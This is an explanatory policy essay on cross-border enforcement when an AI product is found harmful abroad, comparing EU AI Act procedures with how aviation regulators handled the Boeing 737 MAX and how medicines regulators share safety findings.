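# When AI harms found in one country should trigger enforcement in another

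## What is being decided, and who decides it

When a public authority concludes that an artificial intelligence product has harmed people, or is likely to, that conclusion normally has legal force only in the authority's own country. The same product is often used in many other countries, and the authorities there must decide whether to believe the conclusion, whether the harm could happen to their own population, and whether to restrict a product that nobody at home has complained about. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have faced this decision for decades, but it is much newer for AI. The European Union began enforcing its AI Act's rules for general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026.

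In an invented case, a health-advice chatbot in country A tells several users to double a missed dose of a blood thinner, and two of them end up in hospital. A's consumer safety authority investigates, concludes that the chatbot is dangerous and orders the company to stop offering it. The company has its head office in country C. In country B, the same underlying model answers customers' questions in a pharmacy chain's app, in another language and with different instructions. B's authority has received no complaints and learns of A's order from the news.

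The model in B is the same as in A, which is a reason to worry. But almost everything around it differs, including the instructions, filters, language, and users. These surroundings, together with the exact version of the model, make up its deployment configuration, and they may have caused the harm in A or may prevent it in B.

### How one model reaches many countries

A model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model responds. Copying the file costs almost nothing. Recital 97 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four ways for a general-purpose model to come onto the market: software libraries, application programming interfaces (APIs, through which one company's software sends requests to a model on another company's computers), direct download and physical copies. *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act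 compliance deadline*, a summary of official guidelines by the law firm BCLP, adds cloud computing services, chatbots and mobile apps.

The route determines who can still change the product. With an app or an API, the weights normally stay on computers that the developer controls. If A's authority gets the developer to correct the model, the correction can reach B the same day. The developer can also switch the service off in one country and leave it on in another. Nobody has that control over a downloaded file. Anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's knowledge, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data until it is in effect a new model. B's authority can still pursue businesses that use the file in B, but it cannot recall every copy.

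Often, as with the pharmacy chain in B, one company builds a product on a model that another company trained. According to BCLP, if that product is on the EU market, the EU guidelines will likely treat the model's developer as a provider there, with a provider's duties, unless it has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of AI in robots and other machines, describes developers, component makers, integrators and operators similarly spread over several jurisdictions, and says governance can work only if investigators can still trace responsibility from one to the next.

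An authority's powers come from national statute and normally stop at the border. Its officials may not search an office or seize records in another state without that state's consent. A legislature can, however, require foreign companies that sell in its market to follow local rules, as the AI Act does. B can therefore control what the pharmacy app does in B and, if its law extends that far, make demands of the developer in C as a seller in B, but it cannot search the developer's offices without C's consent. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models while they run, describes a similar limit, since tying AI use to a particular territory takes the cooperation of the states across the border.

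### The three roles

A finding is a conclusion by a public authority or court that a product caused harm, is dangerous or broke a rule. A's conclusion about the chatbot is a finding, so A's authority is the finding authority. B's authority, which must decide how to respond, is the receiving authority. C's is the home authority because the developer is based there, even if officials in C have done nothing so far.

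One country may fill two of these roles. If the patients had lived in C, the finding authority would also have been the home authority. With access to the company's engineers and test records, it could have gathered better evidence than A could from hospital files and screenshots. If A instead sends its finding to C's regulator, that regulator is both the home and the receiving authority. It has the best chance of getting the model corrected for everybody, but it is also the most likely to hear from ministers about jobs and exports.

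Identifying the receiving authority can take some work even within one jurisdiction. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists three enforcers for the rules on transparency and prohibited practices. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, handles systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle the other systems, except those that EU institutions use, which the European Data Protection Supervisor handles. If B were an EU member, a complaint under these rules about the developer's own chatbot would go to the AI Office and one about the pharmacy app would go to B's national authority, although both products run on the same weights.

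Few governments have a settled channel for passing such findings on. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, used public information up to the end of August 2026 to rate 24 countries. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring risks, but fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. The share was also below 30% for a combined indicator covering mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Worldwide shares are probably lower, because 13 of the 24 are high-income countries, which scored better overall.

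### What the receiving authority can do

B's options run from almost nothing to a complete prohibition.

| Response | What B's authority does in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Note the finding | Files A's order and watches for similar complaints in B |
| Ask the company questions | Asks which model version the pharmacy app uses, and what the developer changed after A's order |
| Test the model | Puts the dosing questions from A to the app, in B's language |
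| Open a case | Starts a formal investigation, with legal powers for the authority and rights of defence for the company |
| Impose an interim measure | Restricts the product before the investigation ends, for example by blocking answers about doses |
| Fine | Penalises the company for a breach that the authority has established |
| Ban | Prohibits the product or orders its withdrawal, with no end date |

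The EU's powers over general-purpose models cover much of this range. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the AI Office can request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office started near the bottom of the range, sending model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. At the other end, under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before it does, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with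 systemic risk, the Act's term for the risks of the most advanced models, offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The table lists the responses in order of their burden on the company, which roughly matches how much proof an authority should want before it acts, but not how well each response protects people. A fine punishes past conduct but leaves users as exposed as before unless the company also changes the product, while an interim measure can protect them the same day. An authority can also combine steps, such as questioning the company and testing the model while an interim measure is in force.

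### Reliance, recognition and automatic adoption

B can build on A's investigation. Regulators of medicines and medical devices have considered in some detail how far one authority may rely on another's work, and their vocabulary applies here too.

Reliance means giving weight to another authority's work while making one's own decision. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), uses the World Health Organization (WHO) definition, in which the relying authority "remains independent, responsible and accountable" for its decisions. Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, for example, shortens its review of a device that certain foreign regulators have approved, but makes the final decision itself and may ask for more information.

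Recognition means accepting another authority's decision in place of one's own. *A review of international initiatives on pharmaceutical regulatory reliance and recognition* quotes the WHO's phrase for this, "routine acceptance". The United Kingdom, for example, accepts some Australian safety certificates for devices from Australian manufacturers without further review. IMDRF says recognition should rest on evidence that meeting the other regulator's requirements is enough to meet one's own. It also classes recognition as one type of reliance. For findings of danger, it helps to keep recognition and reliance separate because they differ in whose decision it was, which matters most to a company or a court.

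Under automatic adoption, a foreign decision takes effect at home unless the receiving authority decides otherwise. The EU's AI Act includes such a procedure (European Commission, *Article 79*). A national authority that finds an AI system in breach of the Act and a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights orders the company to correct or withdraw it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to do so, the authority restricts the system on its own market and notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in all the other member states must ensure that appropriate restrictions apply on their markets too. The period for objections is 30 days for practices that the Act prohibits outright, which since 2 December 2026 have included AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit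 content. If there is an objection, the Commission consults those involved and evaluates the measure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 81*).

The Act calls the first state's restriction "provisional" because other states may still contest it. The authority has already completed its evaluation by then, so the restriction is not an interim measure. The arrangement also depends on the EU states having the same law and a common referee, and A and B in the invented case have neither. Automatic adoption is possible without these, but it then needs some other basis for trust. For example, some countries adopt airworthiness directives, which are mandatory safety orders for aircraft, directly from the home authority.

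Under reliance, B's officials read A's file on the pharmacy app, run their own tests and decide for themselves. Under recognition, they treat A's finding as settled and order the app to stop giving dosing advice. Under automatic adoption, A's order applies in B from a fixed date, and B's officials need to act only if they want to prevent that.

### Approvals and findings of danger

The Singaporean and Australian examples concern approvals, as does much of the discussion about AI. For example, *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes mutual recognition agreements under which an AI system certified in one region could operate in another if it meets shared baseline requirements. An approval is a judgment that something is safe, whereas A's finding is a judgment that something is dangerous. It would be a mistake to treat the second as simply the reverse of the first and use one rule for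 both.

Showing that a chatbot is safe and showing that it is unsafe require different proof. A claim of safety covers every use the maker intends, including uses that nobody has tested, but two hospital admissions can be enough to show that the chatbot is unsafe in one of those uses. A finding of danger can therefore rest on a few well-documented cases, and it remains good evidence even if A's authority is small or its approval system is weak. However, the finding applies in B only to the extent that the conditions that produced the harm also exist there, a property called transferability.

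A company that wants an approval recognised applies and hands over the file, and it can wait because the product is not yet on sale in the new country. IMDRF advises regulators to make such schemes voluntary and to reward participation with shorter reviews. But nobody applies to have a finding of danger recognised. People in B are already using the product, and the company with the best evidence has reasons to dispute the finding.

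If B wrongly recognises an approval, it exposes its own residents to a harmful product. If it wrongly recognises a finding of danger, the company loses sales and residents lose a useful product.

WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) encourages regulators to use each other's work, but lists vigilance (watching for harm once a product is in use) and market surveillance among the activities that other authorities cannot undertake for them. IMDRF describes a hypothetical regulator that wants to rely on a counterpart's decisions about medical devices already on the market, including restrictions, and the remaining problem in its example is how to exchange confidential information. These positions are compatible because B can adopt A's conclusion about the product, but A knows nothing about who uses the pharmacy app in B or what they ask it.

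Acting on a foreign warning also does not commit a country to accepting foreign approvals, which it may consider worthless. *Physical AI* recommends cross-border safety notifications and coordinated corrective updates, and notes that these do not require "automatic recognition of another jurisdiction's approval".

### The two errors

B's authority can make two mistakes. It can shut down the pharmacy app, which answered thousands of questions correctly, over a fault that was in the instructions written by the company in A and never in the app. Or it can fail to act on a real danger that A had already established, and find out only when B's own hospitals report harm to patients.

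The trigger is the condition that allows or obliges B to act. If it requires more proof, B will act on fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. Better evidence reduces both kinds of error, but collecting it takes time, and users remain exposed to any danger in the meantime unless an interim measure is in place.

Automatic adoption prioritizes not missing dangers, but it means B also adopts A's mistakes. If nine other countries adopt a wrong finding from A, one error produces ten bans, and an eleventh country may mistake those bans for ten independent confirmations. A full investigation by B guards well against false alarms but can leave dangers unaddressed, because it is slow and a small authority may never finish it. It also repeats work that A has done.

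False alarms are also easier to notice than failures to act. A company harmed by a false alarm knows it at once and has lawyers, while a patient whom B failed to protect may never learn that A had issued a warning. This probably pushes authorities towards waiting in ordinary times, though after a scandal the pressure can be to act.

If B questions the developer over a false alarm, it wastes some staff time, but if it bans the app, every customer who found it useful loses access to it. Each response therefore needs its own threshold, set according to how likely the harm is to recur in B and how much B would lose by acting on a false alarm or failing to act on a real harm. A numerical decision rule can combine these quantities.

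## How aviation regulators act on a danger found abroad

Aviation regulators have a settled procedure for passing on a finding of danger. It starts in the country responsible for the aircraft's design, which international rules call the State of Design. For a Boeing this is the United States, and for an Embraer it is Brazil. The countries where airlines register their aircraft are States of Registry. When a design has a fault, the regulator in the State of Design is normally both the home authority and the finding authority. Every regulator with that type of aircraft on its register is a receiving authority.

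These duties come from the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, and its annexes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annexes. Annex 8 covers airworthiness.

### From a fault to an order

The procedure begins with reports from the people who fly and repair aircraft. According to *Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information*, a page from Croatia's civil aviation agency (CCAA), operators and maintenance organisations must tell the authorities and the holder of the type certificate (the official approval of a design) about anything that might make an aircraft unsafe. Under the EU rule reproduced in EASA's *21.A.1 Scope*, certificate holders must also run a system that collects reports of failures, defects, errors and near misses.

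The home authority then decides whether the reports reveal an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, so a botched repair on a single aircraft would not normally qualify.

If the condition meets that test, the authority issues an airworthiness directive, which can require airlines to inspect the aircraft, modify it or operate it differently. Directives are the best-known form of what ICAO calls mandatory continuing airworthiness information. *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022), a paper Brazil presented to ICAO's assembly, quotes Annex 8's definition of this information as "any generally applicable information" that the State of Design has found necessary for continuing airworthiness and safe operation. The State of Design must provide all of it to the States of Registry.

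The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed with several foreign regulators on what such a notice should contain. According to Law Insider's *Unsafe Condition and Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Actions*, a collection of clauses from these agreements, the notice should include the affected models and serial numbers, the cause of the unsafe condition, how the authority detected it, how often it has occurred in service, and the corrective actions with their deadlines. The sender should also give the number of aircraft worldwide that need the work and an estimate of the labour and parts. In an emergency, it should make sure the other authority hears immediately. With this information, the receiving authority can check much of the reasoning for itself.

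The duty covers only what the home authority has itself found necessary. Airlines also depend on the manufacturer's manuals and service bulletins, which they get on commercial terms. Brazil's paper warned that the laws and the political and economic circumstances of several countries can all affect these publications.

### Two ways of receiving a directive

Owners of US-registered aircraft must comply with the FAA's airworthiness directives, but not with foreign ones. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the agency logs each foreign notice in a national database and forwards it to the office responsible for that product. Staff there assess whether an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist on products of the same type design that are, or may later be, on the US register. If so, the FAA begins writing its own directive. Normally it publishes a proposal and takes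 public comments first, but for urgent dangers it can issue an emergency directive, or a final rule that invites comments afterwards. It also writes directives for types that nobody in the United States yet owns, so that an importer must do the required work before the aircraft can get its certificate.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the opposite default. Under its *ED Decision 2019/018/ED* (2019), a directive from the State of Design applies in Europe from its effective date "unless the Agency adopts a different Decision". EASA's *FAQ n.19480* (2019) traces this practice to 2003 and says the agency can depart from it by issuing either a directive that deviates from the foreign one or a statement that it does not adopt the foreign one.

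American regulators practise reliance, as medicines regulators also do, using a foreign regulator's findings to make their own decision, while Europe adopts the foreign order automatically. Suppose that Brazil's regulator orders airlines to inspect a bolt in the wing of an Embraer from 1 June. An airline in Portugal must comply from that date, even if nobody at EASA has read the order. An airline in Texas has no legal duty to inspect the bolt until the FAA has reviewed the notice and issued its own directive, usually after a round of comments except in emergencies.

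The FAA's method takes longer, but a second group of engineers reviews the problem, and airlines that know the aircraft can point out that a repair will not work. EASA's method causes no delay between the two countries and uses little staff time on routine orders. But if the Brazilian order names the wrong bolt, Portuguese mechanics will inspect the wrong bolt until the error is found.

The European default requires only limited trust in foreign regulators. It covers only designs that EASA has validated, or that an EU member state validated before 28 September 2003, so a European regulator has already examined and accepted the foreign approval. It also covers only directives from the State of Design, so a Chinese order about a Boeing has no automatic effect in Europe. A typical directive requires an inspection, a new part or a changed procedure, so adopting a mistaken one usually leads to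 some maintenance work and does not take a fleet out of service.

### What makes the trust possible

Both methods require regulators to trust each other's competence, and the Chicago Convention provides a minimum basis for that trust. ICAO's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a paper from South Africa, quotes Article 33, which requires states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them at least match ICAO's minimum standards. Article 33 covers approvals and does not oblige anyone to accept a finding of danger, but it means that the countries sending and receiving a warning have approved the aircraft against comparable standards. ICAO also audits how well its members oversee safety, and it expanded its airworthiness manual after a request from its audit programme for more guidance on what states must do.

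Countries that trade many aircraft also sign bilateral agreements. Under the *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community* (Council of the European Union, 2011), signed in 2008, each side accepts the other's findings that a design meets agreed standards. The annexes must include provisions to establish and maintain confidence in the other regulator's technical ability, and each regulator may take part in the other's internal quality checks. On request, each must promptly share what it knows about accidents. The agreement also addresses the confidentiality problem that the medical device regulators left open, by barring each side from passing a manufacturer's confidential data to outsiders without the owner's consent, unless the law requires it.

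Under Article 15 of the agreement, either side may take "all appropriate and immediate measures" to protect safety, as long as it informs the other within 15 days. Either side may also ask for consultations, which must take place within 45 days. If they still disagree about a finding of compliance or an approval, either may stop accepting the disputed findings with 30 days' notice. The FAA's procedures with Romania, Britain and others are more cautious about acting alone. If the receiving authority disagrees about whether a condition is unsafe, the two regulators expect that it "will normally consult" the home authority before issuing its own directive, which leaves room to act first in an emergency.

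In the US–EU agreement, each side also agreed to recognise the other's existing system for delegating checks to designated people and companies outside the regulator, and to treat their findings as equal to the regulator's own. By trusting the FAA, European regulators were therefore also trusting the people to whom it had delegated checks, including some at Boeing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. The aircraft had a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it repeatedly. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to the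 agency as new or critical. EASA's original review had concentrated on the new features it knew about, such as the engines, spoilers and cockpit displays.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Regulators then acted quickly through the international procedure. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that warned of repeated nose-down commands and required airlines to add pilot instructions to the flight manual. EASA published it the same day.

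European airlines therefore received the American remedy without delay, but it was too weak. It left the software unchanged and relied on pilots to recognise the fault and respond correctly. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the deaths in the two crashes to 346. According to EASA's summary of Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew had gone through the runaway-stabiliser checklist, the procedure at the centre of the FAA's directive, and the wheel for adjusting the tail by hand was not working.

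China's regulator acted first. At 9:00 on 11 March, about 19 hours after the crash, it told Chinese airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX 8 commercially by 18:00, according to a notice quoted by the travel news site FTN News. Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019) reported that the order covered 96 aircraft. The regulator had little evidence; DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) quotes it as citing two newly delivered aircraft of the same model, both lost in the take-off phase. Indonesia grounded its own aircraft later that day.

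Also on 11 March, the FAA wrote to regulators around the world in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). It noted external reports of similarities between the two crashes, but said it had not received data on which to base any conclusion or action. It added that Boeing was changing MCAS and that the FAA expected to make the changes mandatory no later than April. So the FAA already thought the software needed changing, but judged that the aircraft could keep flying in the meantime.

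Singapore, Australia, India and Malaysia were among the countries that acted on 12 March. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Boeing 737-8 “MAX” and Boeing 737-9 “MAX” Limitation of Operations* (2019) repeats the FAA's sentence about external reports almost word for word, but gives the similarity between the two crashes as a reason to stop all flights. EASA followed that evening, reasoning in *Safety Directive 2019-01* (2019), which applied to foreign airlines, that "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events". Its 2021 report gives a firmer basis, technical evidence pointing to similar causes, but in 2019 EASA claimed only that similar causes were possible.

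EASA also issued a directive for the aircraft type itself, *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019), which lists the corresponding foreign directive as "None". EASA could not rely on automatic adoption because the home authority had not ordered a grounding.

That same day Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said that the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft", according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*. On 13 March Canada banned the aircraft, citing satellite tracking data. Miller and Gillies reported for the Associated Press that the data showed possible but unproven similarities between the flights, and that about 40 countries had acted before Canada. Hours later the FAA reversed itself. Its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited newly refined satellite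 data and evidence from the wreckage about how the crashed plane was configured just after take-off. Japan, Mexico and Russia followed on 14 March, and Algeria and Uruguay were the last to act, on 18 March.

Even then, the FAA found only "some similarities" that justified investigating whether the crashes had the same cause, which was not much more than EASA had relied on the day before. The regulators differed mainly in what they assumed while evidence was missing. The Points Guy, a travel site, described the choice as grounding the aircraft until someone showed that the crashes were unrelated, or letting it fly until someone showed a link.

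The FAA's position had some merit. In 1979 it grounded the DC-10 for a month after a crash in the United States that investigators then traced to a faulty maintenance procedure. In March 2019, a representative of United's pilots said they had flown the MAX 9 for 23,000 hours without any sign of trouble. But that is weak evidence about a fault that appears only when a sensor fails. The FAA counted 387 aircraft of the type worldwide, and two had crashed in similar circumstances within five months. That is a very high rate of loss for a new airliner, and any regulator could calculate it from public facts without waiting for the flight recorders. Many of the 40 countries had little evidence beyond the same reports, though, so their decisions were not 40 independent confirmations of the danger.

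### Whether China acted for political reasons

China's order broke with the usual practice of following the FAA on American aircraft, and some observers thought it was about more than safety. A Washington Post report, published in the South China Morning Post as *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge*, called the order an "unmistakable signal" that the FAA was no longer the only authority in world aviation. China and the United States were then in a trade war, and Boeing was one of the largest American exporters.

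The same report, however, gives a different account of the motive. Chinese officials and pilots said that their regulator had asked the FAA and Boeing safety questions after the Lion Air crash and got evasive answers for months. An authority that cannot get answers from the home authority has a safety reason to stop waiting for it, even if it also has other motives.

The order was also expensive for China. Its airlines were collectively the biggest customers for the aircraft, as Sito and Lee noted in the South China Morning Post, and the 96 grounded planes were about a quarter of all those flying. China's regulator was already known for caution. The Air Current's *China's aviation regulator orders grounding of 737 Max* described a zero-tolerance policy that had reduced efficiency, and reported that North Asia, including China, had not lost a single jet in an accident since 2012. The notice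 mentioned contacting the FAA and Boeing before flights resumed, which a regulator trying to dispute their authority would be unlikely to write. Within two days Britain, Australia and the EU, which had no obvious interest in weakening the FAA, had reached the same decision on similar evidence.

Politics is therefore a weak explanation for the grounding itself, but it is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the length of the ban. China did not end the ban until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA cleared the aircraft and almost two years after EASA did. The grounds China gave in 2019 do not explain the delay, though a stricter review or politics might. An authority can impose a restriction for good safety reasons and then keep it for other reasons, so imposing a restriction and keeping it need separate justification.

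The American decision also had a political side. Boeing's chief executive phoned President Trump on 12 March to defend the aircraft, and senators from both parties called for a grounding. Trump announced the decision himself. ATW, an aviation trade publication, quotes him calling it important "psychologically and in a lot of other ways" and Elwell insisting that "FAA made the decision".

### Coming back into service at different times

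On 18 November 2020, after a 20-month review, the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, a new airworthiness directive replaced the emergency order and required operators to make the corrections before flying the aircraft again. Normally, EASA would have let that directive take effect in Europe automatically.

In September 2019, EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency would not rely on the FAA's clearance alone before letting the Boeing 737 Max fly again. AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) lists his conditions. EASA would approve every design change itself and delegate none to the FAA. It also wanted a wider review of safety-critical systems that the bilateral agreement left to the FAA, a complete understanding of both accidents, and adequate training for crews. Ky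 expected other authorities to want "a second opinion" once the FAA had cleared the aircraft, and added, "It was not like this a year ago."

On 25 January 2021 the MAX was still grounded in Europe, although other authorities had approved its return in the preceding months (Aviation Today, 2021). EASA set out its conditions for return two days later, ten weeks after the FAA. Besides the original fault, its review had found that damage to one bundle of wires could have moved the tail surface without any command. EASA required wiring changes to address this risk, which the original certification should have eliminated. After its own simulator tests, the agency also banned European operators from flying a type of high-precision approach in the MAX. It also found that the weaknesses in Boeing's process extended beyond MCAS.

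This was a useful second opinion, but it took a lot of staff time. By September 2019, EASA had about 20 specialists working on the aircraft and had reviewed more than 500 documents and actions. Ky told the Parliament that, even with a staff of 800, examining every software analysis from every manufacturer was "simply impossible". Most national regulators are far smaller. They could ground the aircraft in a day, but to decide when it was safe to fly again, they had to choose which large regulator to trust.

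Ky also argued that Europe's more structured way of delegating would have prevented a similar failure there. That is hard to accept in full, because EASA had validated the same aircraft without examining the function that caused the crashes. EASA's report attributes this omission to the information it was given, which the bilateral agreement gave it reason to trust.

### When the home authority is slow

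Both the FAA's review and EASA's automatic adoption start when the home authority sends a notice. In November 2018 the home authority sent one quickly, but it required too little. In March 2019 the home authority said it had no basis to act. A receiving authority that acted only on the home authority's orders would have let the aircraft keep flying until 13 March.

Regulators succeeded by using a different power, which let them restrict an aircraft without the home authority's agreement. Article 15 preserves this power for the United States and the EU, and other regulators hold it under national law. They needed a trigger that did not depend on a decision in Washington, and they used a second crash of a new aircraft type in similar circumstances.

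Boeing tried to use its influence, but that alone does not explain the delay. The FAA had approved the design and had told the world in November that a change to the manual would deal with the problem. To ground the aircraft, it had to conclude that its own remedy had failed. Any home authority that has approved a product, or settled for a mild correction, will be in the same position when a second harm occurs.

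AI regulators would have the same weakness, but not the arrangements that made the rest of the aviation system work. One of these is the type certificate, which fixes the identity of a design. When EASA let the MAX fly again, it could require one numbered version of the flight control software on every aircraft. An AI developer can usually change a model, or the instructions around it, without any authority's approval. The FAA's question about products "of the same type design" would therefore have no clear answer for AI, because no certificate defines the type.

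Aviation also has registries. One day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA could tell other regulators that 59 operators flew the MAX and that 74 of the 387 aircraft were on the US register. No authority can produce such a list for a widely used AI model, and even the developer cannot produce one for a model that anyone can download.

Finally, AI has no equivalent of Annex 8, which sets out who must warn whom. Most of the countries that the World Internet Conference rated lack a stable way of notifying others. A duty copied from aviation would also miss many cases, because it falls on the State of Design, and the country that first sees harm from a chatbot will often be one that only uses it. In aviation, such a country has a recognised role. Ethiopia led the investigation into flight 302, and the FAA, Boeing and EASA took part. In the invented case, country A's authority would have no such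 claim on the developer's help, and no duty to tell country B what it had found.

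## How medicines regulators act on a danger found abroad

Medicines law puts much of the duty to warn other countries on the company, whereas in aviation that duty falls mainly on the home authority. Lawmakers can put it on the company because medicines have no equivalent of the State of Design. A company generally needs an approval valid in each country where it sells a drug, so every authority has a licence holder it can question and, if necessary, punish.

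### Reporting harm from anywhere in the world

In the United States, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (section 314.80 of the drug regulations) requires a company with an approved drug to promptly review all the information it receives, foreign or domestic, about harm to people who took it. If a case is serious and unexpected, the company must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days of first hearing about it.

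Under the regulation, a case is serious if it involves death, immediate danger of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if the patient may need treatment to prevent one of these. It is unexpected if the drug's labelling does not list the problem, or lists only a milder or less specific form of it.

Suppose a company sells the same painkiller in Peru and the United States, and the US label mentions raised liver enzymes but nothing more serious. On 1 March the company hears that a patient in Lima has died of liver failure. It must report the death to the FDA by 16 March, even if it doesn't blame the drug, because the regulation covers any harm associated with the drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". The duty applies even if Peru's regulator has made no finding or doesn't know about the death.

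The company must then investigate and send any new information within another 15 days. Each report should give the dose, the lot number and the patient's other medicines, and say whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they resumed it. These details let an official in another country assess the cause without seeing the patient. A distributor whose name is on the label has the same duty, but can meet it by passing every serious case to the approval holder within five days. If a company fails to report, the FDA may withdraw its approval. A report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, so a company's lawyers have one less reason to delay it.

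The duty is narrower for foreign cases than for domestic ones. Companies must also send the FDA periodic reports of reactions that are milder or already known, but these need not include reactions from foreign sales. If a side effect already on the label became much more common abroad, the FDA might not learn of the change through this regulation.

The EU counterpart, Article 107 of Directive 2001/83/EC, also gives companies 15 days to report every serious suspected reaction, inside or outside the EU, whether or not the labelling mentions it. Companies send these reports to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. They have 90 days to report non-serious reactions, and need to report only those that occur in the EU. Article 23 also requires the company to tell the authority at once if any country where the medicine is on sale has prohibited or restricted it.

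### Using another regulator's assessment

An authority that receives such a warning may not have the staff to assess it alone. In its good reliance practices, WHO (2021) encourages medicines regulators to use assessments by others, through either reliance or recognition. Recognition usually requires binding legal provisions, but reliance can also be voluntary or ad hoc.

In both cases the receiving authority remains responsible for what happens in its own country. This is partly because a foreign regulator has no legal duties to the receiving country's patients, and they cannot hold it to account. It is also because a regulator weighs benefits and risks for its own population, and the balance for the same drug can differ elsewhere. WHO lists differences in how common the disease is, what other illnesses patients have, what other medicines they take and whether they have alternative treatments.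 Climate can also matter, because some products deteriorate faster in hot and humid countries.

WHO therefore expects an authority always to verify that the product is the same one the foreign regulator assessed, with the same ingredients, strength, form, intended use and manufacturing process, however much it relies on others. The manufacturer has to confirm this and explain any differences. The authority can then check whether the foreign conclusions apply locally, and if it wants more assurance, it can review part of the data itself or share the work with other regulators.

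WHO also recommends that authorities rely on the original assessment, although it accepts that they may sometimes have to use a decision that itself relied on another authority's. For a finding of danger, using the original assessment helps authorities avoid counting copied bans as independent confirmations.

Most of this guidance was written for approvals, but WHO wants authorities to use reliance for safety monitoring too, as long as the product has not changed since approval. It also expects them to keep enough expertise to monitor local adverse events themselves. A common obstacle is that the receiving authority cannot see the foreign regulator's full assessment because it contains trade secrets or personal data. WHO suggests asking the manufacturer for it first, and then asking that regulator under a confidentiality agreement.

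### The EU–US agreement on factory inspections

The European Union and the United States rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. Both require these factories to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules that keep a medicine's strength and purity consistent. According to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), the two sides sometimes used to inspect the same factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record. They had agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections but never fully implemented that agreement. The main provisions of the current version, an annex in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017), have applied since 1 November 2017.

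Before that, each side had to confirm that the other was competent. The EU assessed the FDA as a single authority. The FDA assessed every member state separately, because each has some discretion in how it applies EU law. From 2014, FDA experts observed the EU's audits of its national inspectorates. These audits used 78 indicators from an international inspection scheme and included accompanying inspectors into factories. The FDA then examined each country's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, training records, sample reports and list of factories. It approved the last country for human medicines, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). The FDA took about five years to assess the 28 countries, even though they already shared the same law and audited one another.

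Each side now accepts the other's inspection documents for factories in the issuing authority's own territory. The annex defines accepting a document as relying on its factual findings. If French inspectors find mould in a factory in Lyon, the FDA can treat the mould as a fact, but it decides for itself whether to warn the company, block imports or do nothing. The FDA confirms that neither side has to copy the other's enforcement action. Their tools also differ, since an EU statement of non-compliance means that the factory's products can no longer be sold in the EU, whereas an FDA warning letter is only advisory. The agreement therefore leaves each authority to make its own decision, as reliance does, although its name refers to recognition.

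The agreement excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, as well as veterinary immunological products such as vaccines. It does not yet cover human vaccines, medicines made from plasma, products still in clinical trials or advanced therapies such as gene therapy. A joint committee was due to consider vaccines and plasma products by July 2022, but in June 2026 EMA still said a decision on them would be made at a later stage.

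Either side can refuse a document if, for example, the report is inconsistent or a product from the factory turns out to be defective, but it must give its reasons. It can also suspend its recognition of a national authority. Under a safeguard clause, each side keeps the right to inspect any factory in the other's territory after giving written notice, though it should do so only exceptionally. Each must also run an alert system that warns the other about defects, recalls and counterfeits.

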